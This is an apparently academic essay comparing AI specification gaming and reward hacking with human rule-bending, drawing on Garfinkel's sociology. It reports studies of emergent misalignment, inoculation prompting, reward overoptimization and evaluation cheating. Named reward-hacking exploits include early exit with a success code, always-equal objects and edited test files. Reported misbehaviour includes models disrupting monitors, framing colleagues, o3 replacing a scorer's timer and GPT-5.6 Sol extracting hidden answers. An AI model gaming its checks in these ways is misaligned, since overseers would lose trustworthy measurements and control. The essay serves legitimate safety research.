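Garfinkel held that what an act is depends on the activity people take it to belong to, so his ticktacktoe players could see the same moved mark as a new game, a joke or cheating. Researchers can try something similar with a language model by keeping the misconduct the same, changing the description of the task around it, and checking whether the resulting model differs.

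*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes an early experiment of this kind, in which Jan Betley and colleagues trained models in 2025 to answer programming requests with code containing security flaws the user had not asked for. The models then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. This is *emergent misalignment*, in which training on one narrow kind of misconduct leads to many other kinds. In another version, the answers were the same, but the user asked for flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a course on security. Models trained on that version showed no wider misconduct in the original tests. Betley and colleagues suspected that the request had provided an explanation for the flaws other than malice.

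### Reading about exploits, then using them

Insecure code harms a user but doesn't game a score. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied reward hacking directly in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute describe the procedure in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, their attempt to reproduce the study.

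The model learned of the exploits either from its instructions or from further pretraining on synthetic documents, such as invented blog posts and research papers, that described them. The standard set of documents neither stressed nor played down any link between reward hacking and other misconduct. After a short warm-up, the researchers trained the model by reinforcement learning on coding tasks that Anthropic used for its own models and that were open to three exploits. A program could stop early with the code that signals success, return an object that compares as equal to anything, or change a file that controls how the tests run.

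Models that discovered the exploits went on to misbehave in evaluations unrelated to the coding tasks, such as ones where they could disrupt a monitoring system or frame a colleague. MacDiarmid and colleagues found no increase in misbehavior after training on the documents alone, so practicing the exploits seems to have caused it. Later safety training on chat-like prompts removed the misbehavior from chat-like tests, but Dubiński and colleagues report that up to 70 percent of it remained in some tests where the model acted as an agent.

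MacDiarmid and colleagues then repeated the training with a prompt that told the model that exploiting the reward was acceptable. They left this prompt out of the evaluations. The wider misconduct fell by 75 to 90 percent, and Anthropic began using the method to train Claude.

The permission did not stop the models from hacking rewards in later use, as Anders and Alex note in *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation*. We should expect this, because the training kept rewarding exploits however they were described in the prompt. The permission did change what else the models learned from using exploits.

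### Inoculation prompting

This method is called *inoculation prompting*. Developers add an instruction to the training prompts that requests or excuses an unwanted behaviour, then leave the instruction out when people use the model. Two groups worked on it independently in 2025 and settled on the same name.

*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) tested its method on data from *School of Reward Hacks* (Mia Taylor and colleagues, 2025). The data are toy conversations, many unrelated to computers, in which an assistant games the way its answers will be assessed. Models trained to imitate the assistant gamed new tasks, including more realistic ones, and some also misbehaved more widely. Training on similar conversations without the gaming did not have that effect.

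Tan and colleagues put the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in front of every training example. When tested without that sentence, the model still gamed its tasks, but it showed much less misconduct of other kinds than a model trained on the unaltered data.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, tried to reduce the gaming itself. They trained a small model, Qwen-2-7B, on solutions that passed the one visible test by hard-coding its answer. In the inoculated version, the training prompt asked for code that would pass this test and fail on other inputs. When later given ordinary prompts, the inoculated model gamed less and solved more problems than the model trained without such a request. With two of the four inoculation prompts, it solved more problems than before training, although every training example was a hack. Four instructions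 unrelated to gaming worked much less well.

In these two experiments, the model learned less of whatever the prompt described. Calling the assistant evil reduced the wider malice but did not reduce the gaming, while asking for the gaming did reduce it. Both groups trained models to imitate fixed examples, whereas in reinforcement learning a model tries things out and learns to repeat what is rewarded. Anders and Alex suggest that a model trained this way may learn to ignore a prompt that always recommends the same thing and hack regardless. Wichers and colleagues saw early signs that inoculation also weakens with longer imitation training.

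### An attempt to reproduce the result

Golechha and colleagues used four openly available models, two Olmo models and two of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models. When the prompt described the exploits but told the models not to use them, all four learned to use them in most settings. When only the synthetic documents described the exploits, the Olmo models learned to use them but the GPT-OSS models didn't.

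Wider misconduct was much less consistent. One Olmo model framed a colleague in 65 percent of trials but disrupted a monitor in only 4 percent. Reading the documents made two of the four models behave worse even before any practice. MacDiarmid and colleagues had not found this in their own work. In those two models, some of the misconduct that would otherwise be attributed to using exploits may come from reading about them.

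Golechha and colleagues also trained the smaller Olmo model six times, each time with a different ending to its prompt. Some endings invited or allowed hacking, one forbade it and one called it misaligned. The model learned to hack in every run, soonest when it was asked to and latest when it was told not to. If an exploit does more damage when it breaks a known rule, wider misconduct should have been most common when hacking was prohibited, but the average was highest when the model was asked to hack. When a reader pointed this out, Golechha and colleagues agreed that the low rates and wide error bars made the experiment hard to interpret. All six runs also used a setting that they later found to dampen wider misconduct. The experiment therefore fails to confirm Anthropic's result, but is only weak evidence against it.

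### Did the model understand that it had permission?

These experiments are better than Garfinkel's in one respect. The researchers chose how to describe the exploit, whereas Garfinkel's players decided for themselves what the odd move was, which left cause and effect uncertain. But Garfinkel's players were interpreting someone else's move as it happened, while the model makes the move itself and the researchers measure its behaviour on other tasks after training.

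A rival explanation does not depend on a shared activity. Training changes a model so that the answers it imitates, or the actions that earn reward, become more likely. If the prompt already makes an answer likely, little needs to change. Tan and colleagues explain inoculation this way, arguing that the prompt makes a trait less surprising and so reduces the pressure on the model to adopt it everywhere. MacDiarmid and colleagues propose that models learn from human writing to associate reward hacking with bad character, and that the prompt interrupts this association. On this view, an update without the prompt strengthens a dishonest persona (a character the model can adopt), while an update with the prompt mostly strengthens the model's tendency to do what the prompt says.

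Several results favour this explanation. Tan and colleagues trained a model on answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. When they trained it with the prompt "You always speak in Spanish", it learned to write in capitals but still answered in English. Speaking Spanish breaks no rule, so the prompt can't have worked by excusing an offence. The sentence about an evil assistant doesn't permit anything either, though an ethnomethodologist could reply that it casts the model as a villain, and people don't blame actors for their characters' crimes.

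The wording of the prompt matters during training. When a model was trained on insecure code, a prompt saying that its code often contains a subtle error prevented wider misconduct, but a similar prompt that didn't mention errors did not. Tan and colleagues also taught a model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish, and the prompt "You are Bob" then worked about as well as one that mentioned Spanish explicitly. Both accounts can explain these results, because a prompt can redefine a task or make an answer less surprising only if it means something to the model.

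The two explanations predict different behaviour after training. If the model understood that an exploit was allowed in one particular exercise, a prompt that withdraws the permission should stop it from cheating, and a prompt that restores the permission should bring back the exploit but not unrelated misconduct. If training merely tied the bad behaviour to features of the prompt, a similarly worded prompt might bring back all of that behaviour, even if the prompt meant the opposite.

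Dubiński and colleagues tested this in one experiment by training GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, among 3,000 ordinary examples, under the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without a prompt, most of the inoculated models rarely or never called themselves Hitler, while models trained without inoculation did so 31 percent of the time. With the training prompt, the inoculated models did so almost every time. "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also triggered the behavior at substantial rates, although these varied greatly between training runs. With a different inoculation prompt, a far narrower range of prompts triggered the behavior, so the effect depends on the wording in ways that are hard to predict.

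In another experiment, the training prompt described a model that gives obviously wrong answers to trivia questions and answers everything else truthfully. A person could easily play this game. But when GPT-4.1 was given the prompt again after training, it gave misaligned answers to 11.6 percent of questions that weren't trivia, which is hard to reconcile with the model having understood the game.

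For that result, GPT-4.1 was trained on answers it had produced itself. When the answers came from another model, the rate was 21.6 percent. After training on its own answers, it also gave no misaligned answers under a harmless variant of the prompt or one with the opposite meaning, which is closer to what we would expect of a model that understood the permission. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 18.4 percent of the time after ordinary inoculated training, but only 3.1 percent after training on examples that included written reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues think this is because the reasoning explains that the user wants a wrong answer. But training on the same examples with the reasoning removed still lowered the rate to 6.3 percent, so the content of the reasoning can account for only part of the improvement. Anthropic's training both uses the model's own attempts and includes reasoning,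 which may be why inoculation worked so well there.

Other work also finds that models handle negation poorly. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used an invented word in the training prompts to mark where bad behaviour belonged. Prompts saying that the word did not apply often still brought out the behaviour, though how strongly varied between runs. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) describes adding neutral and negated prompts to the clean training examples as a possible remedy. People don't need separate practice to learn that "you may not cheat" withdraws "you may cheat".

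*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compared prompts by the internal states they produced in small Qwen models. The closer a prompt's state was to the training prompt's, the more of the suppressed behaviour came back. Similarity in internal state predicted this better than similarity in wording or meaning. The finding, a correlation over two behaviours, suggests that a model sorts situations into kinds, though not always the kinds people would recognise.

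These results favour the rival explanation, at least for models that imitate fixed examples, but human expectations are still relevant. If MacDiarmid and colleagues are right about the association, a model treats reward hacking as part of a bad character because people have written disapprovingly about cheats. Garfinkel's account helps explain why such writing exists, but a model can learn the association without taking part in a game.

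A sharper test would vary who gives the permission. A contestant who takes a shortcut is not cheating if the organiser has allowed it, but permission from another contestant makes no difference. Researchers could train one model with permission from the developer and another with the same words from someone who has no authority over the task. Before training, they would check that both prompts make the exploit equally likely. If only the developer's permission reduced wider misconduct, that would be good evidence that the model distinguishes an allowed move from a merely expected one.

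### A harmless reason to seek a high score

Anders and Alex propose going beyond permission by giving the model an acceptable reason to exploit. Before reinforcement learning, developers would teach it to want a high score on the current task for its own sake. They call this a *spillway motivation*, after the channel that carries excess water safely past a dam. Training that rewards exploits might then strengthen this limited desire instead of a wish for power. Once the model is in use, developers would tell it that it will get the maximum score whatever it does, which should leave it free to follow its other motives.

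They think this might work in some cases where inoculation fails, because before reinforcement learning begins, it would change what the model associates with reward hacking. They also warn that a model that regards score-seeking as acceptable may exploit earlier and more often in training, and that it may tie its new skills to the pursuit of a score and so work less hard once it believes the score is guaranteed. The proposal also assumes that the model exploits to achieve a goal. If it has simply learned to end the program early whenever the tests look difficult, promising it full marks will make no difference. Anders and Alex had not reported any experiments when they published the idea.

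## How does optimisation pressure differ from human rule-bending?

Anders and Alex's proposal would work only on a system that has a reason to exploit its score. People who bend a rule almost always have a reason. They often need nerve too, as Garfinkel's students found when he sent them to haggle in shops.

### Haggling over a fixed price

Talcott Parsons, the sociologist who supervised Garfinkel's doctorate, and Neil Smelser held that shoppers pay the price on the label because they internalised a "one-price" norm as they grew up (recounted in vom Lehn, 2023, *Bargaining on Street-markets as "Experiment in Miniature"*). If so, students who had to bargain should have felt afraid and ashamed, and the sales staff should have been anxious and annoyed.

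Garfinkel asked 135 students to offer salespeople much less than the asking price for goods. Sixty-eight had to try once, for something that cost two dollars or less. The other 67 had to try six times, three for goods in that range and three for goods costing at least fifty dollars. About a fifth of the first group refused or gave up partway, compared with 3 percent of the second. In both groups, fear was most common before the first attempt and on approaching the salesperson. Most of those who tried more than once said they were enjoying it by the third time. The sales staff were mostly untroubled, and only one got angry.

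Many of the students with six attempts were surprised to find that they had a realistic chance of a discount, and they planned to keep haggling, especially over expensive things. Garfinkel doesn't say how many discounts they got, but later fieldwork makes their discovery believable. *Bargaining at Retail Stores* (Shelegia and Sherman, 2016) reports a study of nearly 300 shops in Vienna, where a discount was more likely on more expensive products, on goods not already on sale, and from small firms. Shelegia and Sherman suggest that shoppers in the West may rarely bargain because they assume a posted price is final.

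The expectation had lasted partly because nobody tested it. Garfinkel concludes that sociologists who describe shoppers as obeying a rule make them look like "cultural dopes", since many shoppers are only avoiding an awkward situation in which they might learn that the rule is weak. He adds that the more important a rule is, the less likely people are to have learned about it by testing it. One exercise about one rule can't establish that, but the result contrasts with ticktacktoe, where nearly all players reacted when a student moved their mark. People defend some expectations, but others last mainly because people are afraid to test them, and it is hard to know which kind an expectation is without testing it.

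### Bending a rule at work

People at work more often bend rules they intend to keep than challenge them openly, as hagglers do. Don Zimmerman's *The Practicalities of Rule Use* (1970) describes receptionists at a public welfare office who assigned applicants to caseworkers in order of arrival. When one long interview held up a caseworker's next applicant, the senior receptionist broke the order and sent that applicant to another caseworker. The receptionists considered this a sensible use of the rule, because they thought its purpose was to get everyone seen without undue delay.

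The program in CoastRunners followed the scoring rules but defeated their purpose, whereas the receptionist departed from the rule to serve its purpose. She suspended it for one applicant and then went back to it. If her colleagues had asked why, she could have pointed to the person waiting.

Egon Bittner (1965), in *The Concept of Organization*, describes a more ambiguous skill that he calls the "gambit of compliance". Someone who uses it respects a rule while finding in it the means to do whatever needs doing. For example, a clerk who has to close incomplete applications on Friday might record a missing signature as "under query" to give the applicant the weekend to supply it. The clerk could also do this to hide a backlog from a manager. In either case, the clerk needs a reading of the rule that colleagues would accept or at least find hard to reject.

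People also use loopholes against the person who gave the instruction. *Loopholes* (Bridgers et al., 2025) opens with an episode from the Russian revolution of 1917, when officers ordered Cossack cavalry to block a march of mill-workers. The Cossacks lined up their horses across the road, as ordered, and then sat still while the marchers ducked underneath. In a domestic example, a parent tells a child to put the tablet down, and the child puts it down on the table and keeps watching the film.

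These psychologists report three studies. In the first, loopholes were widespread, and people used them most often with equals or with those who had authority over them. In the second, people reliably distinguished using a loophole from both complying and refusing. In the third, people predicted that others would be most likely to use a loophole when their goals conflicted with their partner's and refusing had negative consequences, though what people predict may differ from what they do. The prediction fits the Cossacks well, since they did not want to stop the march but could not safely disobey.

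A loophole of this kind protects the person who uses it because he can say that he did as he was told. Using one therefore requires a good understanding of the instruction. The Cossacks had to know both what the officers wanted and how else their words could be interpreted.

### Picking the best of a thousand answers

None of this is necessary when a procedure selects by score. Suppose a language model writes a thousand answers to a question, and a *reward model*, a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer, picks the one it rates highest. Engineers call this best-of-n sampling. The language model doesn't change, and each answer may be an ordinary attempt at the question. But the reward model makes mistakes, and with a thousand answers to choose from, the winner may well be one that it overrates. If so, the procedure has exploited a flaw in the score, although no part of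 it was searching for flaws.

Under reinforcement learning, an exploit that occurs once by accident can also become a habit if it scores higher than the alternatives, even if there is no reason behind it.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a simple calculation of how much such selection improves quality. They assume that each answer's score is its true quality plus an independent random error, both normally distributed. If an answer scores s points above average, its expected quality is above average by s times the share of the score's variance that comes from quality. When quality and error have equal variance, an answer that scores two points above average is expected to be only one point better than average.

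Selecting harder would still improve quality in this model, though by less than the score suggests. Gao and colleagues found that quality eventually fell, so random error can't be the whole explanation. They suspect the decline happens mainly because optimisation leads to answers unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may favour length without limit, and the optimised model will keep lengthening its answers after extra length has stopped helping.

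### Where the true reward peaks

Gao and colleagues needed more measurements than they could afford to collect from people, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. This model compared pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy reward models on its choices. They then optimised language models against the proxies, which let them measure both the proxy reward and the gold reward, which stood for the true reward, at every stage.

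They measured optimisation by the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* between the optimised policy and the starting policy. To calculate it, one takes an answer from the optimised policy, divides its probability under that policy by its probability under the starting policy, and takes the natural logarithm. The divergence is the average of this value over answers sampled from the optimised policy. Two identical policies have a divergence of zero. If the optimised policy always gives the same answer, and the starting policy gave that answer once in a thousand times, the divergence is ln 1,000, or about 6.9.

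Let d be the square root of the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, the gold reward, measured from its starting value, closely followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d),

where α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. The slope of this curve is α − β log d − β. It reaches zero, and the reward reaches its peak, where log d = α/β − 1. Putting this value back into the formula gives a peak height of β times d. The whole gain has gone when log d = α/β, which is always about 2.7 times as far from the start as the peak, whatever the constants.

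Taking α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, which are illustrative values, the peak comes where log d = 2:

| Distance d | KL divergence | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 3.0 | 9 | 1.14 |
| 7.4 | 55 | 1.48 |
| 12.0 | 144 | 1.24 |
| 20.1 | 403 | 0.00 |
| 25.0 | 625 | −1.09 |

The help desk, with its nine units of effort, showed the same rise and fall. In the experiments, the proxy score kept climbing roughly in proportion to d over long distances, so someone watching only the proxy would have seen steady progress. The formula can't be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite, but Gao and colleagues tried other forms, which fitted worse.

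KL divergence is only a rough measure of optimisation pressure, because best-of-n sampling uses far less of it than reinforcement learning for a similar effect and follows a different curve, d(α − βd). Picking the best of 1,000 answers corresponds to a divergence of about 6, and picking the best of 60,000 to about 10. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using results up to 1,000 answers and then tested it successfully at 60,000, which is better evidence than fitting a curve afterwards.

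The experiment is also limited because its "true" reward was the score of another model, the gold model. The curve therefore leaves out any difference between what labellers choose and what people want. If the gold model had never learned one of Garfinkel's background expectancies, the optimised model could violate it without changing the measured reward.

### Later curves and sudden changes

These experiments used models from the GPT-3 generation, so their exact numbers are now mainly of historical interest, but the shape of the curve has held up better. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same curve fits methods that train directly on people's preferences without a separate reward model. The study used GPT-4's judgement of which answers were better in place of the gold reward. A correction that discouraged long answers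 did not stop the decline and may have made it worse.

Gao and colleagues had not found a clear formula for how the curve depends on the amount of human feedback. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. If M is the number of comparisons behind a reward model and K is the KL divergence its user allows, the best achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and K.

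The reasoning treats answers as random draws from a normal distribution. The best of N such draws exceeds the average by an amount that grows roughly as the square root of log N. M comparisons can involve at most 2M different answers, so the data can't help find an answer better than the best of those. Allowing more divergence than about log M therefore brings no further guaranteed gain and risks over-optimisation. Increasing the comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises log M only from 6.4 to 12.6, which roughly doubles the usable divergence.

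Aouad and colleagues tested the formula over that range, with a 70-billion-parameter model in place of the human judges. For their smallest reward model, it explained 99.2 percent of the variation in peak gain. A formula using log M without the square root explained almost as much (99.0 percent), but one proportional to M explained only 57.1 percent. They selected among answers from a fixed model rather than training a new policy, so the formula still needs testing in reinforcement learning. If it holds, the amount of safe optimisation grows very slowly with the amount of human judgement.

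Failure may also come more suddenly than one would expect from smooth curves. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built four environments with faulty rewards and varied the agents' size, training time, fineness of control and noise in what they observed. More capable agents often got more proxy reward and less true reward. In some cases, behaviour changed abruptly at a threshold and the true reward dropped sharply. As a hypothetical example, a boat program that can steer only coarsely might never manage the tight circle in the lagoon, and so would race properly until someone improved its steering.

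Gao and colleagues found no such effect of capability when they compared two sizes of language model. The larger model started out better and gained less from optimisation, but its true reward peaked at almost the same divergence as the smaller one's. They compared only two sizes, and they warned that their curves might not hold for models able to manipulate a reward model deliberately. Cursor and Anthropic report mixed results for newer models, which don't resolve the question. Capability makes more exploits available, but developers' choices in training affect whether a model uses them.

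### When an agent works out an exploit

Bridgers and colleagues remark that current machines don't wilfully misunderstand goals "any more than a bridge is lazy by virtue of falling down". This is right about the boat and best-of-n sampling, but harder to accept for the models tested by METR and by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues. OpenAI's o3 replaced the scorer's timing function, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet read the program that would check its summary. Neither needed thousands of attempts at the task to find its exploit.

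It makes sense to ask what motive an agent that plans in this way has, even if the answer is uncertain and its written reasoning may be misleading. Best-of-n sampling has no motive, because it consists only of attempts and a score.

Selection still matters for an agent that deliberates, because training has shaped how it deliberates. In the pairs of models that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared, the ones with more reinforcement learning gamed more often, including on tasks unlike those they were trained on. Training may have selected a general habit, such as checking how a task will be graded, which the model then uses to work out an exploit nobody has rewarded. An engineer who wants to prevent the exploit can change what training rewards, or change what the agent knows and whom it can consult while it works, as Zhong and colleagues did when they let models ask for human help.

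### Differences of degree and of kind

With selection and deliberation separate, the comparison with people has three columns:

| | A person bending a rule | Selection by score | An agent working out an exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search volume | A few attempts, plus what others have learned | Thousands or millions of attempts | Sometimes one attempt, after reasoning |
| Cost of a test | Time, nerve, reputation | Computing time | Computing time |
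| Exposure to sanction | Complaints, embarrassment, dismissal | A lower score | A lower score in training; objections in use, if anyone is watching |
| Need for a justification | Usually at least an excuse in reserve | None | None unless someone asks, but it can often produce one |
| Stopping point | The need is met or the excuse wears thin | The score stops rising or someone ends the run | The agent judges the task finished or runs out of time |

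Optimisation involves far more search than human rule-bending, but the difference is one of degree. Garfinkel's 135 students could have made at most 470 attempts between them, while Aouad and colleagues scored 8,192 answers to each of 128 questions, over a million in total. But people also search collectively and share what they find, as travellers did with hidden-city ticketing.

The fear that discourages testing also varies in degree. The students' fear was worst at the first attempt and had mostly given way to enjoyment by the third, so even a little practice made them less reluctant to test a price. A professional negotiator presumably feels almost none. Optimisation is as undeterred from the start as a negotiator becomes with practice, and it is as likely to test expectations that people would actually defend as those that people only imagine others would defend.

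A person can treat a sanction such as a fine as a price, and a training process in effect treats every penalty that way. But a person can also learn from a complaint what somebody objects to, and use that in situations the complaint never mentioned. In selection by score, an objection has an effect only if someone turns it into a different score. Gao and colleagues' formula gives a rough estimate of how much this helps. In the numerical case above, one long run to a distance of 20.1 ends with no gain. If developers stop halfway, collect new human judgements of the model's current behaviour and train a fresh reward model on them, each half gains about 1.4, for a total of about 2.8. This assumes that distances add up and that the constants stay the same, which the researchers regard as simplifications. The new judgements help because people can see what the model has started doing and mark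 down answers that the old reward model overrated.

Selection by score differs in kind from human rule-bending because it needs no justification. People who use a loophole must appear to be doing what they were told, or the loophole won't protect them. This limits them to exploits that fit some reading of the instruction, as the child with the tablet relies on the word "down". Selection has no such limit, so it also finds exploits that no person could offer as an excuse. One example is the single opening bracket from Lyu and colleagues' experiments, which a student could hardly explain as a misunderstanding of the question.

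Selected exploits may still look justified. When people or language models award the score, answers that appear legitimate tend to score better, as the robot hand did by hovering in front of the camera. Selection then produces the appearance of legitimacy too, and there need not be anyone who would defend the exploit if challenged. An agent that deliberates is different because it can consider whether a reading of its instructions could be defended. Claude Mythos Preview's habit of rationalising around constraints is an example. In this respect, such an agent is more like Bittner's office worker than the boat.

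People stop bending a rule partly because they may have to justify it to others. The receptionist suspended the order of arrival for one applicant, and if she had done so all morning, her colleagues would have asked what was going on. She also cared about things other than speed. An optimiser continues as long as the score rises and nobody ends the run. Engineers often add a penalty on KL divergence to restrain it, but Gao and colleagues found that in their set-up this had much the same effect on the true reward as stopping early. The penalty limits how far the policy moves, whether the change is harmless or harmful. A person with a single overriding goal and no colleagues might go on just as long, so I think the difference is one of degree, though usually a very large one.

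### The teachers of Chicago

People under strong incentives also game their scores, so the contrast might seem to arise only from comparing people under little pressure with machines under a lot. *Rotten Apples* (Jacob and Levitt, 2003), a study of cheating in Chicago's public schools, provides good evidence for this objection. The city had begun to attach serious consequences to standardised tests, both for pupils, who might have to repeat a year, and for schools with low scores.

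Jacob and Levitt looked for classrooms where scores rose sharply but the gains disappeared the next year, when the pupils had a different teacher, and where the pattern of answers was unlikely. For example, many pupils might give the same answers to a run of consecutive questions if a teacher had filled in or corrected part of their answer sheets. They estimated that serious cheating by teachers or administrators took place in at least 4 to 5 percent of elementary classrooms each year, and that its frequency responded strongly to fairly small changes in incentives.

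The teachers knew what the test was for and had a great deal to lose, but some of them cheated. So background expectancies do not always keep people honest, and people, like machines, can respond to scores. Their case also shows that stronger incentives can change human behaviour in the direction we would predict for an optimiser.

However, it doesn't remove the other differences. The estimate is a minimum, because the method catches only fairly blatant cases, but it is consistent with a large majority of teachers having faced similar incentives without altering answers. Those who did alter answers had to do it in secret. Under Bridgers and colleagues' distinction, changing a pupil's answers is hidden non-compliance rather than a loophole, because no teacher could show a parent the altered sheet and claim to have followed the instructions. A teacher who drilled her class on likely questions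 would be closer to using a loophole. She could defend the drilling in public, and Jacob and Levitt's method would not detect it.

Selection can also work on people. Suppose a school district promoted the teachers with the highest test scores every year and dismissed those with the lowest, without asking how they got their scores. After twenty years, its staff would include good teachers, teachers who drill for the test and some who cheat. The proportion who inflated their results might have grown even if no teacher had ever changed her behaviour in response to the incentive. Each teacher would have her own reasons for what she did, but those reasons need not explain why the district ended up with so many teachers who inflated their results. The difference in kind is therefore between selecting behaviour by its score and deciding what to do, and both processes can shape the behaviour of people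 and machines.

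## Does the ethnomethodological account explain gaming or only redescribe it?

Selection by score explains why the boat in CoastRunners kept circling, without reference to what people expect of a race. An account based on background expectancies has to add something to that explanation. Otherwise it is like the medical student's answer in Molière's *The Imaginary Invalid*. Asked why opium puts people to sleep, he replies that it has a sleep-inducing power, which is true but only repeats the question in other words.

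Four tests distinguish an explanation from an answer like his. An explanation should identify the cause independently of the effect, say what would have happened without that cause, predict new cases, and, for specification gaming, tell a designer what to change. The explanation that opium makes people drowsy because it contains morphine passes all four. Chemists can detect morphine in a sample that nobody has swallowed, and removing it takes away most of the effect. Other preparations that contain it also make people drowsy, and a doctor who wants a patient to stay awake knows what to leave out.

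### The charge of circularity

By definition, specification gaming defeats what an objective was meant to achieve, so every case involves something that people wanted but did not fully state. If we call the boat's circling in CoastRunners "gaming" because it violated an expectation, then saying it happened because the program violated an expectation only repeats the description. No case could count against this explanation. If the circling had pleased OpenAI's researchers, they would have called it clever, and nobody would have looked for a violated expectation.

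It is also too easy to find an expectation afterwards, because we can write a suitable one for any result that somebody dislikes. "Boats should finish the course", "boats should not catch fire" and "nobody should score by going round in circles" all fit what happened, and we can't tell from the result which of them mattered.

Even good evidence that the researchers had this expectation would not show that it caused the program's behavior. Suppose they had written "the boat should finish the course" before training and sealed the note in an envelope. The note would prove what they expected, but the program would have circled in the same way if they had expected nothing, because no part of the training depended on the note. Their expectation justifies calling the result gaming, but it did not cause the circling.

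The decision to call something gaming can still have large consequences, as METR found in June 2026 when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long skilled people need for it. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR counted such attempts:

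| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | not given |

All three estimates come from the same runs and differ only in how they treat cheating. Counting it as failure assumes that the model would not have solved the task honestly, while leaving it out removes all the data for several of the long tasks. METR considers none of the figures a robust measurement. Its definition of cheating contrasts exploits with solving a task within the "expected evaluation constraints", and somebody has to decide what those are. But classifying every attempt correctly would still not explain why GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often.

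CAISI's *Background* (2025), a page on cheating from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the US standards institute NIST, separates these two questions. CAISI defines a solution as cheating if it violates the evaluator's intent, even if it breaks no rule in the model's instructions. CAISI asks whether the test measured what it was supposed to measure, and doesn't try to establish whether the model understood that it was violating the intent or should have. Finding the answer online doesn't show that a model can solve the problem, whatever the model took the rules to be.

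The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) puts more weight on stated limits. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as an action that reaches the goal by a shortcut the task should not permit and is either outside the task's scope or explicitly disallowed by the rules. If a model looks up a published solution and no rule forbids it, CAISI could call that cheating at once, while AISI would first have to decide whether the search was within scope. The two institutes might therefore count different amounts of gaming in the same transcripts.

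### Recording expectations before the run

Part of the circularity charge can be answered by finding out, before the system runs, what people expect. CAISI already does something like this. Many of its test problems come with an intended solution, such as the fix that a software project's own developers made. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes giving this solution to several language models that review the transcripts, along with a list of known ways to cheat and examples of what to flag and what to ignore. Each reviewer rates its confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI averages the ratings. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* (2025) reports that the reviewers spotted unintended solutions more reliably once they had the intended one.

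An intended solution is only a rough record of what people expect, because an honest solution can also differ from it. For example, a reviewer who compared AlphaGo's Move 37 with what experts would have played would have flagged it. CAISI also discovered some of its own expectations late. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, it added a rule against looking up the answers online only after reading the models' transcripts.

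A stricter test would start with people who do the kind of work in question. Researchers could show them possible solutions to each task, some ordinary, some inventive and some containing exploits that systems had used elsewhere, and ask whether a colleague who handed in each solution would have done the job. Asking them to list their expectations instead would reveal little, since Garfinkel's point is that people can't say beforehand what they rely on. The researchers would keep the solutions on which nearly everybody agreed and seal the verdicts before any model attempted the tasks. Judges who did not know the scores would then match the models' attempts to the sealed solutions, and a new panel would assess any attempt that matched none of them.

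No published study seems to have done this. Such a study would show whether the expectations were real and shared, but they would have to improve predictions before we could say they explain anything. Lyu and colleagues could already use just two frequencies to predict quite well which flaw a model would exploit first. If adding people's verdicts made such predictions more accurate, the expectations would help explain gaming.

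The improvement would probably be small where a fixed program awards the score, because people's opinions don't affect the score during training. It might be larger where people or language models award the score, since what they take for granted helps determine what earns reward. For example, when a simulated robot hand only appeared to grasp an object, the evaluator filled in what she could not see, as people ordinarily do. A background expectancy was part of the cause of this exploit, but it was the evaluator's expectancy.

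The same study could also compare explanations of why models game. One group of models would receive only the task. A second would also receive a plain account of what people in that line of work would reject. A third would be told, besides the task, only that somebody would read the attempt and might ask about it. If models game because they lack background, the second group should improve most. If they game because nobody holds them to account, the third group should improve even without new information about the task.

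### How the three claims do

The evidence for the incompleteness claim doesn't depend on gaming. Garfinkel could show that the clinic's coding instructions relied on unstated knowledge even if nobody had misused them. But specifications that nobody games have gaps too, so a gap makes gaming possible without explaining why it happens in some cases and not others. Someone who accepts the claim can't say what would have happened under a complete specification, because they deny that one is possible, but they can say that a particular clause would have blocked a particular exploit. The claim also implies that patched rules will have further gaps, which gives designers a reason to plan for continual revision, but it can't be used to predict which gaps a system will exploit.

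The missing-background claim is a better explanation in form because it could turn out to be false. Researchers can check separately whether a system knows what people want, as Choi and colleagues did when they asked models how many gold rings the user wanted. If the claim is right, a system with this knowledge should game less, and designers could reduce gaming by supplying whatever is missing. Gaming should also decline as models come to understand people better. METR's finding about GPT-5.6 Sol, a recent and capable model, is hard to reconcile with that prediction. When AISI compared models on cybersecurity tasks, it found no clear relation between capability and cheating, and every model it tested tried to cheat some of the time.

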